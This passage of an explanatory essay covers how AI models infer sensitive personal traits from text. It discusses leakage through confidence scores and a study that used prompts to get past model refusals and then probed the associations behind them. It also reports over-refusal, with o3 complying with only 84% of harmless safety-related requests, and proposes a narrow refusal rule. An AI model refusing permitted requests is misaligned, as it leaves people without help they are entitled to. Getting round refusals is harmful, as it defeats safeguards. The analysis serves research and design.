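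Removing the causes from the options reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. An attacker who had to pick between two causes was right 51% to 58% of the time when given only the chosen category, and 63% to 75% when given all the scores, compared with 50% by chance. Adding a separate confidence rating to the chosen category increased leakage without consistently making the answers more useful.

These experiments didn't involve personal traits, but a recruitment program that asks a model to sort applicants would use the same kind of scores. For sensitive traits, a provider could withhold the scores as well as the answer. This would make little difference to honest chatbot users, who don't see the scores anyway. For ordinary traits, a verbal hedge such as "the spelling suggests Britain, but many other writers use it" helps a user judge how far to trust the answer. Hedges are also harder to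 sort people by than numbers, although another model could probably convert them back into numbers.

### Problems with declining

A model that declines to answer may still have the information. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied questions that three small open models usually refused, such as what a country's average IQ is. They used prompts designed to get past the refusals and recorded the answers, which reflect the models' associations and need not be true. A linear probe could often predict these answers from a model's activations as it processed a neutral sentence about the country, with correlations above 0.8 for IQ. For some traits of occupations, the probe's predictions also matched the models' choices when comparing two occupations.

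The training had therefore taught the models not to state the answers, but not removed the associations behind them. It is less clear whether these associations affect ordinary conversations, because the researchers obtained the comparisons by bypassing the models' refusals. The study covered countries, occupations, political figures and made-up names, but the researchers never gave the models anything written by the people named.

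Declining still matters, since the user in case A can't learn anything from an association that the model never expresses, and a recruiter can't reject an applicant because of it. But a refusal, however well worded, doesn't prevent an unrequested inference from affecting advice on salaries or films. Developers can test for this effect by asking the same question with and without hints about the user's background, and they can train the model to give equivalent answers where the background should make no difference.

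The opposite risk is that a model refuses too much. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports that o3 complied with only 84% of harmless requests that touched on safety topics in its standard test. A model that refused to discuss anyone's health, sexuality or politics would fail people who have good reasons to ask:

- Someone in crisis needs a model that notices signs of suicidal intent even if nobody asks it to look for them.
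- A student may want to know whether the narrator of a novel is in love with his friend.
- Researchers who study bias need models to make guesses, as GPT-4o mini did when it described invented people's sexual orientation.
- People may ask what strangers could infer from their own posts, so that they can remove the clues before publishing.

A narrow rule avoids most of these problems. The model declines only when the user asks about a sensitive trait that the text doesn't state, and the trait belongs to an identifiable living person other than the user. The rule doesn't cover fictional narrators, and researchers can use invented people or texts whose authors have consented. If a user is in crisis, the model can respond to what they have written without giving or storing a diagnosis. If it still infers something about the user's health, the provider needs a legal basis, but protecting someone's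 life is a much stronger justification than curiosity about a friend.

Under the narrow rule, the user in case A could still paste in the friend's messages and claim to have written them, and the model has no reliable way to check. Refusing to analyse anyone's writing for sensitive traits would close this gap, but it would also turn away people who want to protect themselves. A better solution is for the model to point out revealing passages without saying what they suggest about the writer. Someone who wants to hide their sexual orientation already knows what it is, and only needs to know that a reader might notice the holiday photo or the name of the bar. The model would also be showing a dishonest user where to look, though he would still have to draw his own conclusion from messages he had already read.
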